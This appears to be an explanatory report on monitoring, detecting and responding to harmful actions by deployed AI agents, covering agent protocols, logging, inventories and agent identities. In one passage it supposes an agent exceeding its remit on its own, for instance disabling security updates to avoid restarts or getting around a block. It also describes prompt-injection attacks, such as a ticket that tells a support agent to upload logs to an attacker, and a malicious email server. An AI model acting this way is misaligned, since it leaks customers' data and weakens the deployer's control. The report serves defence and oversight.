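# Security operations for deployed AI agents: logging, anomaly detection, automated response and oversight committees

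## What an agent deployment consists of and what security operations do

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. Deployers, the organisations that put agents to work on their own systems or for their customers, use them to answer complaints, approve purchases and patch machines. Security operations is the work of watching an organisation's computer systems for signs of attack, stopping what goes wrong and working out afterwards what happened. Its methods predate AI agents and were developed for people, servers and ordinary programs. An agent does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It holds real credentials, as an employee does, and runs at machine speed, but any text it reads while working can change what it does next.

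### How an agent works

An online shop, for example, might use a support agent to answer customers who write in about late parcels or wrong sizes. The agent reads each ticket, looks up the order in a database and replies by email.

An agent deployment is built around a language model, which on its own can only produce text. The deployer supplies standing instructions that set out the job and its limits. Tools are functions that the surrounding program will run when the model outputs a request for them, in this case one to read a ticket, one to query orders and one to send an email. Credentials are the keys or tokens those functions use to log in to the ticket system, the database and the mail server. Memory is whatever the program stores and later includes in the model's input, such as the earlier steps of the same ticket or a note about the customer from last month. *Careful adoption of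 agentic AI services*, joint guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, lists much the same components and adds that some agents create sub-agents to handle parts of a task.

The surrounding program runs a loop. It sends the model the instructions, the ticket and a description of the tools. The model replies with either a finished answer or a request for a tool call, such as a query for order 48213. The program makes the call with the agent's credentials, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces an answer or the program reaches a limit on steps. Each complete run is a session, and its ordered record, including the prompts, tool calls, results and any human approvals, is a trace.

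A reviewer who has read all of the support agent's code still can't know in what order it will call its tools or whom it will email. Traditional security review assumes that reviewers can work out what a program may do by reading its source. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, point out that agents break this assumption by design, because people want an agent that meets an error to try another route.

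### What the protocols do

Developers used to connect each model to each tool by hand. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaced that with a common message format. The application that runs the model, called the host, creates clients, each connected to exactly one server, and the servers provide tools and data. According to the protocol's architecture description, the host enforces consent and security policy, and each server receives only the context it needs, never the whole conversation. A tool call is a short message containing the tool's name and arguments. Since the revision of 28 July 2026, the protocol has had no sessions of its own, so each message is self-contained (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

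Agent-to-agent protocols let one agent hand work to another, perhaps at a different company. The best known is A2A, which Google published in April 2025 and which had the support of more than 150 organisations a year later (Linux Foundation, *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, 2026). It standardises four objects: a card that describes an agent and how to reach it, a task with an identifier and a state, the messages about the task, and the artifacts that the task produces (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). A2A does not show how the other agent does the work. If the shop's support agent passes a query to a courier's agent, the shop can record that the task went from "working" to "completed", but it cannot see through A2A which tools the courier's agent used.

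OAuth deals with a narrower problem, letting software act for someone without holding that person's password. The user approves the request at an authorization server, which issues an access token. The software then sends the token with every call, and the service that holds the data checks it. A token carries scopes, such as permission to read files but not to write them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) adapts OAuth 2.1 to MCP connections over the web. A server must refuse tokens meant for any other server, and if a call exceeds the token's scopes, the server should return an error naming the scope required. People who build on MCP don't have to implement any of this. Errico and colleagues cite research by the security firm Knostic, which found more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet without authentication. Even where a deployer does use OAuth, a valid token shows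 only that the support agent may read orders, not whether it has a legitimate reason to read a particular order.

### Prompt injection and three sources of harm

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an agent reads, so that it acts for someone other than its user. The Record, a security news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it for interview. This works because the model receives its instructions, the CV and everything else as one run of text. Developers can train a model to give more weight to some parts of the text than to others, or filter its input, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that all such methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none.

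The title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers learned to prevent it by passing the typed text to the database separately from the command. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's view that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely. The agency prefers to treat the model as a "confusable deputy", a system that an attacker can trick into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. A deployer who accepts this view will plan for some attacks to succeed. A hijacked session is a run in which the agent acts on an attacker's injected instructions.

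Errico and colleagues distinguish three sources of harm, one of which is attackers who plant text. These attackers have no access to the agent itself and don't need it. In the paper's example, a customer writes in a support ticket that, to debug the problem, the agent should collect all the logs it can reach, compress them and upload them to an address the attacker controls. The attack works only if the agent has access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out, a combination called the "lethal trifecta". The shop's support agent has all three and could hardly do its job without them.

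Harm can also come from tool suppliers. An unofficial MCP server for Postmark, an email delivery service, sent attackers a blind copy of every message that passed through it. An agent using that server would have behaved normally, and its trace would show an ordinary request to send an email, because the theft took place inside the tool. The official MCP registry offers little protection against this. According to Errico and colleagues, a supplier gets listed by proving ownership of a code repository or web domain, without any review of the code, and can change a trusted server after people have adopted it. ASD's ACSC describes a worse, hypothetical case in which a deployer adds a third-party scheduling component to a ticket-handling agent and gives the component broad access at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component inherits its permissions, because nobody checks them again at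 each call, and moves on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

The remaining source is the agent itself, with no attacker involved. It may print a password while debugging, or find a way around a block. In an example from ASD's ACSC, an agent whose job is to keep a server running might turn off security updates because they force restarts. The support agent might settle a dispute over a misdelivered parcel by sending one customer another customer's address. Every call in such a session is well formed and within the agent's permissions, and there is no hostile text for a search to find.

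Misuse by a legitimate user does not fit neatly into any of the three. In another of the ASD's ACSC scenarios, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update on all machines and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the insider is not in the group authorized to delete them. To a defender this resembles prompt injection, except that the harmful instruction comes through the proper channel.

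### Security operations before agents

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches for and handles security incidents. It commonly works in tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes tier 1 analysts who take the first look at alerts, tier 2 analysts who investigate those that remain, and a third tier that does forensic work and hunts for threats.

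A security operations team's main tool is the SIEM (security information and event management) system. It collects logs from firewalls, laptops, servers and applications, converts them to a common format, and checks them against rules and a baseline of normal activity. Analysts can also search the collected logs later instead of logging in to each machine. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) system acts on the SIEM's alerts. It runs playbooks, which are sequences of response steps for one kind of incident, and can quarantine a machine, block network traffic or revoke a credential without waiting for a person. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (ASD's ACSC, 2025) advises organisations to install a SOAR only after they have a SIEM that produces good alerts and a team experienced in using it, because a poorly configured SOAR treats ordinary behaviour as an attack and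 cuts off working services.

The vocabulary that security operations use for what happens on a system comes largely from NIST, the US standards institute. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computer system, and an adverse event as an event with a negative consequence. An incident is an occurrence that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, or that breaks a law or a security policy, or that is about to do either.

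Suppose an accountant's account logs in from Lisbon, logs in again from Jakarta twenty minutes later, and then downloads 4,000 files. Each event is unremarkable on its own, but a SIEM rule connects them and raises an alert. A tier 1 analyst checks for an innocent explanation, such as a company network that routes traffic through Asia, and if there is one, closes the alert as a false positive. If not, the analyst compares the facts with the organisation's written criteria and declares an incident. Someone then takes charge of the response and ranks the incident against the others in progress. Nelson and colleagues insist that teams should not simply handle incidents in the order they arrive. A playbook ends the account's open sessions and blocks its password. This is containment, which stops an incident from spreading before anyone knows its cause. Investigators then establish how the intruder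 got in and what the files contained, and the account goes back into use once they have fixed the weakness. The team also has to decide when to cut the intruder off, because doing so at once limits the damage, while watching for another hour may reveal what else the intruder controls.

Much of this applies to agents, but the signals in the Lisbon case do not. A hijacked support agent logs in from the usual server, with its own credentials, and calls the tools it always calls. ASD's ACSC gives a similar example of a purchasing agent whose misuse is discovered late because the audit logs look legitimate. The definition of an incident clearly covers a hijacking, but it may not cover the over-helpful agent, since the deployer gave that agent authority over everything it touched. Its conduct arguably counts as an incident only if it broke a policy the deployer had written down.

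### Two halves of agent security

Security work for a deployed agent has two parts. The first is prevention. The deployer gives each agent its own identity, grants it only the permissions its job requires, runs it in a sandbox (an isolated environment from which it can reach little else) and checks incoming text for planted instructions. The second is detection, response and oversight, which means noticing that a session has gone wrong, stopping it, finding out what happened, and deciding what the agent may do from then on. Nelson and colleagues divide security work in general in a similar way, but they group governance with preparation. For agents it makes more sense to group oversight with detection and response, because a decision to restrict or withdraw an agent depends on the findings of monitoring and investigation.

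Prevention can remove a good deal of harm outright, and where it can, a deployer should prefer it to detection. In the support agent example, the shop could restrict the email tool to the address on the ticket. This would keep planted instructions from sending order records to a third party, but it wouldn't stop this attack, because the attacker wrote the ticket and the address on it is the attacker's. The shop could then restrict the order query to orders placed from that address. That would stop the attack, but the agent could no longer help anyone who received a present or ordered under an old account. At some point the shop will stop adding restrictions for the sake of its customers, and monitoring has to cover whatever harm is still possible.

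### The support agent in figures

The support agent handles 10,000 sessions a day, and each produces about 20 recorded events, such as prompts, tool calls and results. Attackers hijack one session in 10,000. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

The deployment produces 200,000 events a day, far fewer than the tens of billions that large SIEM installations take in, and has one hijacked session a day on average. If hijackings were independent, more than a third of days would have none. In practice they would probably come in bursts, because an attacker who finds wording that works has good reason to reuse it. On an average day, about 20 of the 200,000 events belong to a hijacked session, and most of those 20 look like events from ordinary sessions.

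The base rate is the share of sessions that are actually hijacked or harmful, which is 0.01% in this example. SOC analysts are already familiar with odds of this order. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. That figure is a share of alerts, not sessions, so it isn't evidence for the rate in the example. If anything, those analysts face a harder problem, because an alert is an event that a rule has already flagged as suspicious.

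## Why a protocol cannot supply detection and response

If the shop's support agent reaches its orders and mail through MCP, every harmful call it makes will travel as an MCP message. Catching those calls in the protocol would let its developers write the check once for every deployer. The two best-known agent protocols contain more security rules than some critics acknowledge, but the rules don't cover detecting a hijacked session or deciding what to do about one.

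### What MCP and A2A ask for

The current revision of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, uses capitalised words to show how binding each rule is, as many internet standards do. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason, and MAY marks an option. The same words in lower case have no binding force.

The firmest rules apply to servers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires a server to validate the inputs to its tools, implement proper access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitise its outputs. These four rules contradict an individual draft posted at the IETF, the internet standards body, which describes MCP as having no binding security requirements. But the specification leaves the shop to decide what counts as "proper" access, such as whether the support agent should be able to read every order in the database.

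For clients, the same document mostly makes recommendations. A client should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, and log tool usage for audit. A person should always be able to deny a call. The specification's opening page says that hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but "must" is in lower case, not the capitals that mark a formal requirement. The same page acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

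MCP's optional OAuth scheme is meant for servers on the web. A server that runs as a program on the user's machine should instead take its credentials from the environment, the settings the machine passes to a program when it starts (Model Context Protocol). Clients and servers should also state their name and version in their messages, but these are self-reported and the protocol does not verify them. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns developers not to rely on them for security decisions. A server's log may therefore contain the name "shop-support-agent" even if the shop's agent did not make the call.

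The recommendation to log tool usage doesn't specify how long to keep the records or who should read them. The July revision deprecated the built-in way for servers to send log messages to clients, in favor of ordinary error output or OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting logs and traces (Model Context Protocol (2026)).

A2A reached version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, according to AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, an unofficial wiki. Its authentication rule is stricter than MCP's. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that a server must authenticate incoming requests, but each implementation decides what an authenticated caller may do. Version 1.0 also has a task state for work that cannot continue without a credential or a human approval. If the courier's agent needs permission to redirect a parcel, it can put the task into this state, and the shop's agent can answer, refuse or pass the request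 to a person. Ghumare stresses that the state itself grants nothing, and that a credential obtained during one interruption doesn't automatically cover later messages on the same task.

The A2A project's 2025 enterprise guidance, written before version 1.0, recommends detailed logs on both sides, identifiers that link them, and an audit trail for events such as task creation. A deployer who followed all these recommendations would have good records but would still need someone to examine them.

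### What the messages leave out

In the hijacking from the previous section, the support agent reads a ticket, looks up an order and emails the details to the attacker. If the ticket system, the order database and the mail service each have their own MCP server, each server receives one valid request. The harm comes from the combination, which sends data from the database to an address from the ticket, and no server has the whole conversation. Because MCP messages are self-contained, a client may also send requests from unrelated sessions over one connection, so two consecutive queries to the order server may concern different customers.

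The host, which runs the model, does have all three calls and could check for the combination. But the specification doesn't define what to check for, and the host can't observe what happens inside the mail service or on another company's host.

A server can also check a call's form and authority without checking its purpose. An MCP tool definition lists the parameters a tool accepts and their types, so a server can verify that a recipient is a valid email address. With OAuth, it can verify that the caller may send email, but a call that sends email to the attacker's address passes both checks.

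MCP recommends confirmation prompts because a person might notice what is wrong with a call. These prompts make sense when the user is an employee using an assistant. The support agent's user is the customer who wrote the ticket, and in a hijacked session that customer is the attacker, so staff would have to approve the calls. At one 20-second approval per session, 10,000 sessions a day would take about 56 hours of staff time. That is seven people working full shifts, with reason to refuse once in 10,000 times. In practice the shop will require approval for a few kinds of call, and choosing them takes knowledge of the shop's business that no protocol designer has.

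A protocol also cannot supply a judgement about what is normal. Fifty order queries in one session might be routine for an agent that compiles the weekly returns report and alarming for one that answers a single customer, though the messages could be identical. Someone has to keep a baseline for each agent. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a separate specification for software that sits between agents and MCP servers, provides a baseline for tool definitions. The gateway compares each definition with a stored copy and grades the severity of any change. This works because a tool definition is a short text that should stay the same from day to day. The same comparison would not work for an agent's behaviour, which should vary with the tickets it handles.

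Suppose the SOC suspects a hijacking on the Monday before Christmas. Stopping the agent would leave about 400 tickets an hour unanswered, while leaving it running might expose more customers' addresses. A specification can set defaults for such cases. Microsoft's sets one for component failures, requiring the gateway to deny the call when one of its components fails. That seems right for an email tool, because the shop can send the message later, but if an agent orders blood for a hospital, a broken scanner that blocked every call could do more harm than the attack it was meant to stop.

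A person also has to make that decision and be accountable for it, but agent protocols assign duties to hosts, clients and servers, which are all programs. A future revision could add an emergency contact field to every server's description, but it couldn't ensure that the contact answers a call at night or has the authority to switch off an agent that the sales department depends on.

Some of these limits are easier to change than others. MCP isolates servers from one another by design, partly for privacy, and a later revision could require clients to attach a session identifier to every call. But even if a protocol sent complete traces to a central monitor, the messages would not include what the shop wants from its agent, what an hour without it costs or who is in charge.

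Much of this argument appears in a paper by Errico and two colleagues, who have a commercial interest in it. They work for Vanta, which sells compliance software; MintMCP, which sells an MCP gateway; and Darktrace, which sells anomaly detection. The paper recommends all three kinds of product. It also says the specification has no mandatory security mechanisms, which overlooks the binding rules for servers. Both are reasons to treat its recommendations with some caution. But the protocol's own developers also say that MCP cannot enforce good practice, so that claim doesn't depend on the paper alone.

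### The Postmark server

The unofficial Postmark server, exposed in September 2025, shows how little a valid exchange can reveal about what a server does. Suppose the shop used it. The agent asks the server to send an email and supplies the customer's address, a subject and the text. The server passes the message to Postmark's delivery service with a second address in the blind-copy field. The service delivers the email to both addresses, and the server reports success to the agent.

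| Party | What it could observe | What it could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and host | A valid call to a familiar tool, and a result reporting success | That the server had added a recipient |
| Postmark's delivery service | A message from a known account with one open and one blind recipient | Whether the shop wanted the second copy |
| Customer | The expected email | That anyone else had received it |
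| Shop's SOC | Whatever records it had collected | Anything amiss, if it had collected only the host's records |

Only the malicious server had the information to show both what the agent had asked for and that nobody at the shop had asked for the blind copy. Postmark could not treat a blind copy alone as abuse, because businesses commonly use blind copies to feed archives and sales systems.

None of the safeguards in MCP would have helped much. The server had a credential for the shop's Postmark account because it needed one to do its job. A confirmation prompt shows the inputs before the call, but the extra address wasn't among them. A client that followed the advice to log its tool usage would have recorded each theft as a normal call, and a rule requiring servers to keep logs would have relied on the malicious server to record its own thefts. A sandbox that let the server contact only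 Postmark would still have let the copies through, because Postmark delivered them.

Comparing two records would have exposed the theft. The host's log listed the recipients the agent had requested, and Postmark's delivery records listed one more for every message. If the shop normally wrote to one customer at a time, a single unknown address would have accounted for half of all deliveries. A SIEM rule could have caught the extra recipient on the first email, if the shop was collecting Postmark's delivery records and someone had thought to write the rule. By comparing customers, Postmark could also have noticed unrelated accounts starting to send blind copies to the same address. Both comparisons need records from outside the exchange between the agent and the server.

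### The case for building more into protocols

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), the Linux Foundation body that hosts A2A, says that several changes in the July revision of MCP look like technical details but serve as governance tools, and it calls the new trace fields "really an audit spine". These optional fields let a client send a trace identifier in a standard format. If the support agent's host created one identifier per session and attached it to every call, and if each server logged it, an analyst could find all 20 or so events of a suspicious session with one search. This would restore much of what is lost by isolating the servers.

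The revision also requires web requests to carry the name of the tool in a header, so a gateway can block a particular tool without reading the rest of the message (Model Context Protocol). Servers that need to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, should issue an explicit identifier for it. The client then includes that identifier in each later call, where it can be logged. However, Forkast, a news site, reports that the loss of protocol-level sessions makes it harder to track requests and apply policies consistently. The security vendor Akamai says the same change ends the theft of session identifiers, but that developers now have to build the critical security boundaries themselves.

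A2A has gone further towards supporting day-to-day operations. Version 1.0 lets a client list its tasks, filter them by state and cancel them. Ghumare describes the listing function as the difference between a protocol for a single exchange and one for an operations console. The shop could use it to find every task it had open with a courier's misbehaving agent, then ask the agent to stop each one. But someone at the shop would first have to conclude that the agent was misbehaving, and the tasks would stop only if the agent complied. Ghumare also acknowledges that records remain fragmented. One request can pass through A2A to an agent that calls MCP servers through a gateway, and developers have to instrument each layer separately.

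Some proposals go beyond both protocols. *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten steps by which one agent delegates work to another. The requesting agent finds candidates in a directory, checks their credentials and reputation, and opens an encrypted channel. The two agents then sign a binding that lists the capabilities on offer and the terms. During the work, the requester continuously monitors quality and compliance with security requirements. Afterwards it either commits to the result or aborts, with procedures for cleanup and compensation. The last step updates reputations and audit logs.

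The protocol specifies detection and response, but its monitoring step can catch only problems that the requester can observe. The Postmark server would probably have passed, because every email arrived on time with the right text, and its reputation would have risen with each one. The signed binding would have been useful later as evidence of who had promised what.

*OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) describes an infrastructure for registering, publishing and finding agents and tools across organisations. Version 1.1, from November 2026, provides for audit records of registration and publication, responses to compromised keys, and the suspension or revocation of credentials, with the new status passed on through the network. It also includes a matrix of responsibilities for providers, registries and callers. In the Postmark case, verified provenance could have shown the shop that the server didn't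 come from Postmark, and once the theft was discovered, a revocation could have reached users who don't follow security news. But somebody would still have had to discover the theft by other means. Xu explicitly leaves application-specific reasoning and business logic outside the protocol, and presents the design as an evolving reference architecture, not a finished standard.

Revocation already has its own, more mature standard, the Shared Signals Framework. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, publishes it so that organisations can warn each other about changes in the security of an account or session. A transmitter sends signed notices to receivers that have subscribed to them. A companion specification defines the notices, including one for a revoked session and one for a changed credential.

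If the shop suspended its support agent, the shop's identity provider could notify the mail service and the ticket system at once, which could then cut the agent off before its access tokens expire. The Shared Signals framework standardises the notice, but the shop still decides when to revoke access, and each receiver decides how to respond. MCP's authorization rules build on many OAuth and OpenID standards but not on Shared Signals, so a deployer who wants these notices for agents has to arrange them separately.

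### Where the division falls

The Agentic AI Foundation mentions that no standards-track change to MCP can become final without a matching scenario in the conformance suite, the set of automated tests for software that implements the protocol. This rule is a fairly good test of what belongs in a protocol. A conformance test can establish that a client sends a well-formed trace identifier, that a server rejects a token meant for another server, or that a signature on a record is valid. The formats of identities, approval requests, audit records and revocation notices can all be tested this way, so they can be standardised. Standard formats help deployers a good deal because a SIEM can then combine records from different suppliers without custom work for each.

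Exchanging test messages cannot show whether fifty order queries are too many for this agent, whether an analyst read yesterday's alerts, or whether the shop was right to keep answering tickets before Christmas. A standard can require a deployer to have a policy on these questions, and an auditor can check that the policy exists, but people who know the business and are accountable for the result have to decide its content.

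Even the protections that a protocol can standardise work only for those who switch them on. Forkast cites a count by the security firm Trend Micro, which found 492 MCP servers reachable over the network without authentication or encryption. Together they exposed 1,402 tools. Support for MCP doesn't guarantee that a supplier's server authenticates or logs calls, so a deployer has to check each server.

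## Finding every agent and making its actions attributable

A deployer can check only the agents and servers it knows about. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Of these, 82% said their organisation had found previously unknown agents in the past year, and 68% reported high confidence in their view of their agents. Token Security, which sells tools for finding agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The 82% figure is hard to interpret because an organisation that searches well will find more unknown agents than one that never looks.

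### Where to look

Suppose the shop has two agents. Everyone knows about the first, the support agent. The second is a desktop agent that a returns clerk installed on a work laptop to fill in refund forms through the browser.

The quickest place to start is the identity provider, the service that checks logins and issues tokens. When someone allows an application to read company mail or files, the provider records who consented and to which permissions. Agents that log in other ways leave no such record. In *Securing Autonomous AI Agents*, another Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey, 44% of respondents used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. The clerk's agent leaves no consent record either, because it works in a browser where the clerk is already logged in.

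Cloud platforms and software services keep registries of the agents people build on them, but each registry covers only its own platform. A script that calls a model every night from an old server looks like any other script. In the January survey, unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms with custom tools and assistants (47%).

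Endpoint scans look for agent programs on laptops and servers, and can find the clerk's agent if the scanner recognises it. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) lists only four products that Microsoft's runtime protection for local agents supported in November 2026. All four were coding tools, and the feature was still in beta. Searching installed programs by name could cover more agents, but someone has to keep the list of names current, and the search won't reach a personal laptop.

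Gateway traffic can reveal agents that no scanner recognises. Microsoft's Global Secure Access inspects internet traffic from staff devices, ties agent activity to a user, device and process, and labels an agent "shadow" if the organisation hasn't registered it (Microsoft). It can inspect only traffic that passes through it. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) describes how inspection built for ordinary web requests stops working when a connection switches to WebSocket, a protocol for continuous two-way traffic.

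Invoices, expense claims and cloud bills may expose an agent that left no technical trace, because somebody usually pays for the model. They won't reveal agents that run on free accounts, come bundled with existing subscriptions, or share a registered agent's API key. Many companies may also struggle to use these records. *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026), a report from the AI security software vendor WitnessAI based on a Harris Poll survey of 300 senior decision-makers, found that organisations were deploying agents faster than they were building financial visibility and ownership structures.

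If the clerk uses a free account on a personal laptop at home, all five sources will probably miss the agent. The shop can still ask staff what they use, and they're more likely to answer if registration is quick and doesn't automatically mean losing the tool. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026) says more generally that teams evade security requirements when they become too burdensome.

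The organization then has to match the results, because the same agent can easily appear as an application ID in a consent record, a program on a device in an endpoint scan, and only a supplier's name on an invoice. It then compares the matched results with the register. For each agent that isn't registered, it has to find the user and decide whether to allow the agent.

### What an inventory entry needs

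*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes a registry that holds each agent's identifiers, version, owner, lifecycle state and risk tier, but incident response teams need more information than this.

| Field | Entry for the support agent | Use in an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service, plus a named engineer | Someone can judge whether the behaviour was expected |
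| Purpose | Answer questions about late parcels and wrong sizes | Work outside this purpose stands out |
| Model and version | Model release and version of the standing instructions | A change in behaviour may follow an update |
| Tools | Ticket reader, order query, email, with the server for each | The shop can find every agent that uses a malicious server |
| Data | Names, addresses, order histories | The shop knows whose data may have leaked |
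| Credentials | The agent's identity and the location of its keys | Responders know what to revoke |
| Permitted actions | Read orders and email customers, but give no refunds | Investigators can identify a breach of policy |
| Level of autonomy | Sends most emails without approval | Responders know which actions nobody reviewed |
| How to stop it | Who can disable it, and who answers tickets afterwards | Nobody has to work this out at night |

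The Coalition for Secure AI grades agents' autonomy from L0, a fixed script, to L5, an open-ended agent with broad authority. An L3 agent plans several steps within one domain, with review, and an L4 agent pursues a goal and adapts along the way. The support agent falls between the two because it stays within one domain but nobody reviews most of its emails. The exact grade matters little here because the paper treats every agent from L3 upwards as high capability and recommends its strictest controls when such an agent handles personal data.

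The owner field needs two names because the person who understands an agent's purpose often can't administer it. Microsoft's identity system calls the business contact a sponsor and the technical contact an owner. It requires a sponsor when someone creates an agent, but the owner is optional (Microsoft).

### Three identities, three log lines

Suppose an attacker hijacks the support agent, and at 10:42 the agent emails a customer's order details to the attacker. How the agent logged in determines what the mail service records. The log lines below are invented and simplified.

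In the first version, Brandt, the engineer who built the agent, gave it a personal login.

```
10:42:18 mail.send to=buyer77@mail.example user=t.brandt
```

An investigator can conclude only that someone or something with Brandt's credentials sent the email. Brandt is the obvious suspect, and blocking the login would stop Brandt's own work as well as the agent.

In the second version, the support agent shares a service account with an agent that compiles returns reports and another that sends newsletters.

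```
10:42:18 mail.send to=buyer77@mail.example user=svc-customer-care
```

This suggests Brandt was not responsible, provided no staff can use the account, but it leaves three agents to examine. The investigator would have to compare the time with each agent's records, if they exist. Disabling the account would stop all three agents.

In the third version, the agent has its own identity, and the shop has recorded a delegation from Duarte, the head of customer service.

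```
10:42:18 mail.send to=buyer77@mail.example actor=support-agent version=14
         session=7c1e grant=G-031 granted_by=h.duarte decision=allow
```

Now the investigator knows which agent sent the email, in which session and under whose authority, and can look up the trace to find the ticket with the planted instructions. Responders can disable only this agent. Duarte is accountable for putting the agent to work, but the line doesn't indicate that Duarte asked for this email or why the agent sent it.

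When an employee asks an assistant to do something, the token can identify both of them. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording the employee as the subject and the agent as the actor, so that the agent never impersonates the person. The support agent's sessions involve no employee, only a customer who isn't in the shop's directory. The agent acts under a standing delegation, which the shop has to link to each log line through the inventory.

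### How common each choice is

In its response to NIST on 6 March 2026, the OpenID Foundation described credential sharing between people and agents as the most pressing security threat to agent systems today, ahead of any new technical exploit. Contributors reported that private equity firms had AI assistants log in to email and file stores as partners of the firm while examining possible acquisitions, and that insurers had agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. In each case the logs attributed the agent's actions to the person. The Foundation also points out that anomaly detection assumes each credential belongs to one actor with consistent habits, so when an agent uses a person's login, it is harder to notice a thief using it too.

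These are members' observations without counts, and the group includes security vendors, but survey figures support the claim that the practice is widespread. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 31% of the 228 IT and security professionals in a January 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey let agents work under a person's identity, and 43% used shared or generic service accounts. Only 36% gave agents a dedicated identity. The figures overlap because many organisations use several methods. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% in the same survey couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's.

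*Securing Autonomous AI Agents*, a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 285 IT and security professionals, provides the best available figure on tracing actions. The survey ran online in September and October 2025, and only 28% of respondents could reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system" in all their environments. Tracing an action to a system isn't enough to find a responsible person, so the share who could trace actions to a person is presumably lower. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, paid for this survey, and Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey with 228 respondents. Both companies helped write the questions, and both have a reason to want the problem to look large. Even so, the questions would have to be very biased to produce this result if most organisations could trace their agents.

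### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft's identity provider, Entra ID, has a separate kind of identity for agents. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) describes four objects. A blueprint is a template that holds the credentials. A blueprint principal represents the blueprint in one organisation's directory and manages the agents made from it. An agent identity is the account an agent uses. An optional agent user account lets the agent act like an ordinary member of staff, for example by having a mailbox.

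The agent identity has no credentials of its own. To send an email, the support agent's software first authenticates as the blueprint and receives an exchange token for that one agent identity. It then exchanges this for an access token for the mail service. The access token contains the agent's ID, a code that marks it as an agent, and optionally the blueprint's ID. If the agent is working for an employee, the token also lists the employee as its subject. If the agent is working alone, as the support agent is, the token identifies only the agent (Microsoft). Auth0, another identity provider, also lists the user as the subject but identifies the agent in a differently named field, so a deployer with both products has to map one field to the other.

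This arrangement produces something close to the third log line, with a few gaps. Entra's audit logs have a field that identifies agents (Microsoft), but the activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach mail and files, list an agent as an ordinary application. An analyst has to join the Graph logs to the sign-in logs to learn that the application was an agent (Microsoft).

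Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can take over every agent made from it. If an outside supplier publishes the blueprint, its credentials stay with the supplier and the shop can't see them. A log line that names "support-agent" therefore shows only that whoever acted had the blueprint's credentials. This is usually the agent but could be an intruder.

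In Entra, agents can inherit permissions from the blueprint principal, and Compass Security found that these don't appear on the agent's own record. An inventory that copies only that record will understate what the agent can do. Compass Security also found that a blueprint principal can always create more agent identities, even when no such permission is visible, so the number of agents can grow between reviews.

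### Orphans, leavers and sub-agents

An orphaned agent still has access after no one needs it any more. Only 21% of respondents in the January survey of 418 had a formal process for retiring agents (Cloud Security Alliance). An agent can also be only partly retired, when someone switches off its user account and its mailbox disappears but the agent identity keeps receiving tokens. This worry is common enough that Rencore, which sells governance software for Microsoft services, includes a check for it.

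Microsoft has a policy in preview that notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* on Entradiff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. This should remove abandoned experiments, but it will miss an agent that still compiles a nightly report nobody uses, because that agent is always active. To find such an agent, the organization has to ask its owner whether anyone still wants the report.

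The listed owner of an agent may have left the company. If the support agent runs on Brandt's login and Brandt resigns, the shop can close the account and stop the agent, or keep a former employee's account open so the agent can run. Giving the agent its own identity avoids this, but the inventory still needs to list a new owner. Entra's workflows can alert the leaver's manager and any cosponsors, and transfer the sponsorship to the manager (Microsoft). Without these workflows, sponsorship transfers without notice, according to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*. The owner field then looks complete, although the new sponsor may never have heard of the agent. Asking sponsors to reconfirm each agent every few months would reveal such cases, and Entra has that feature in preview too.

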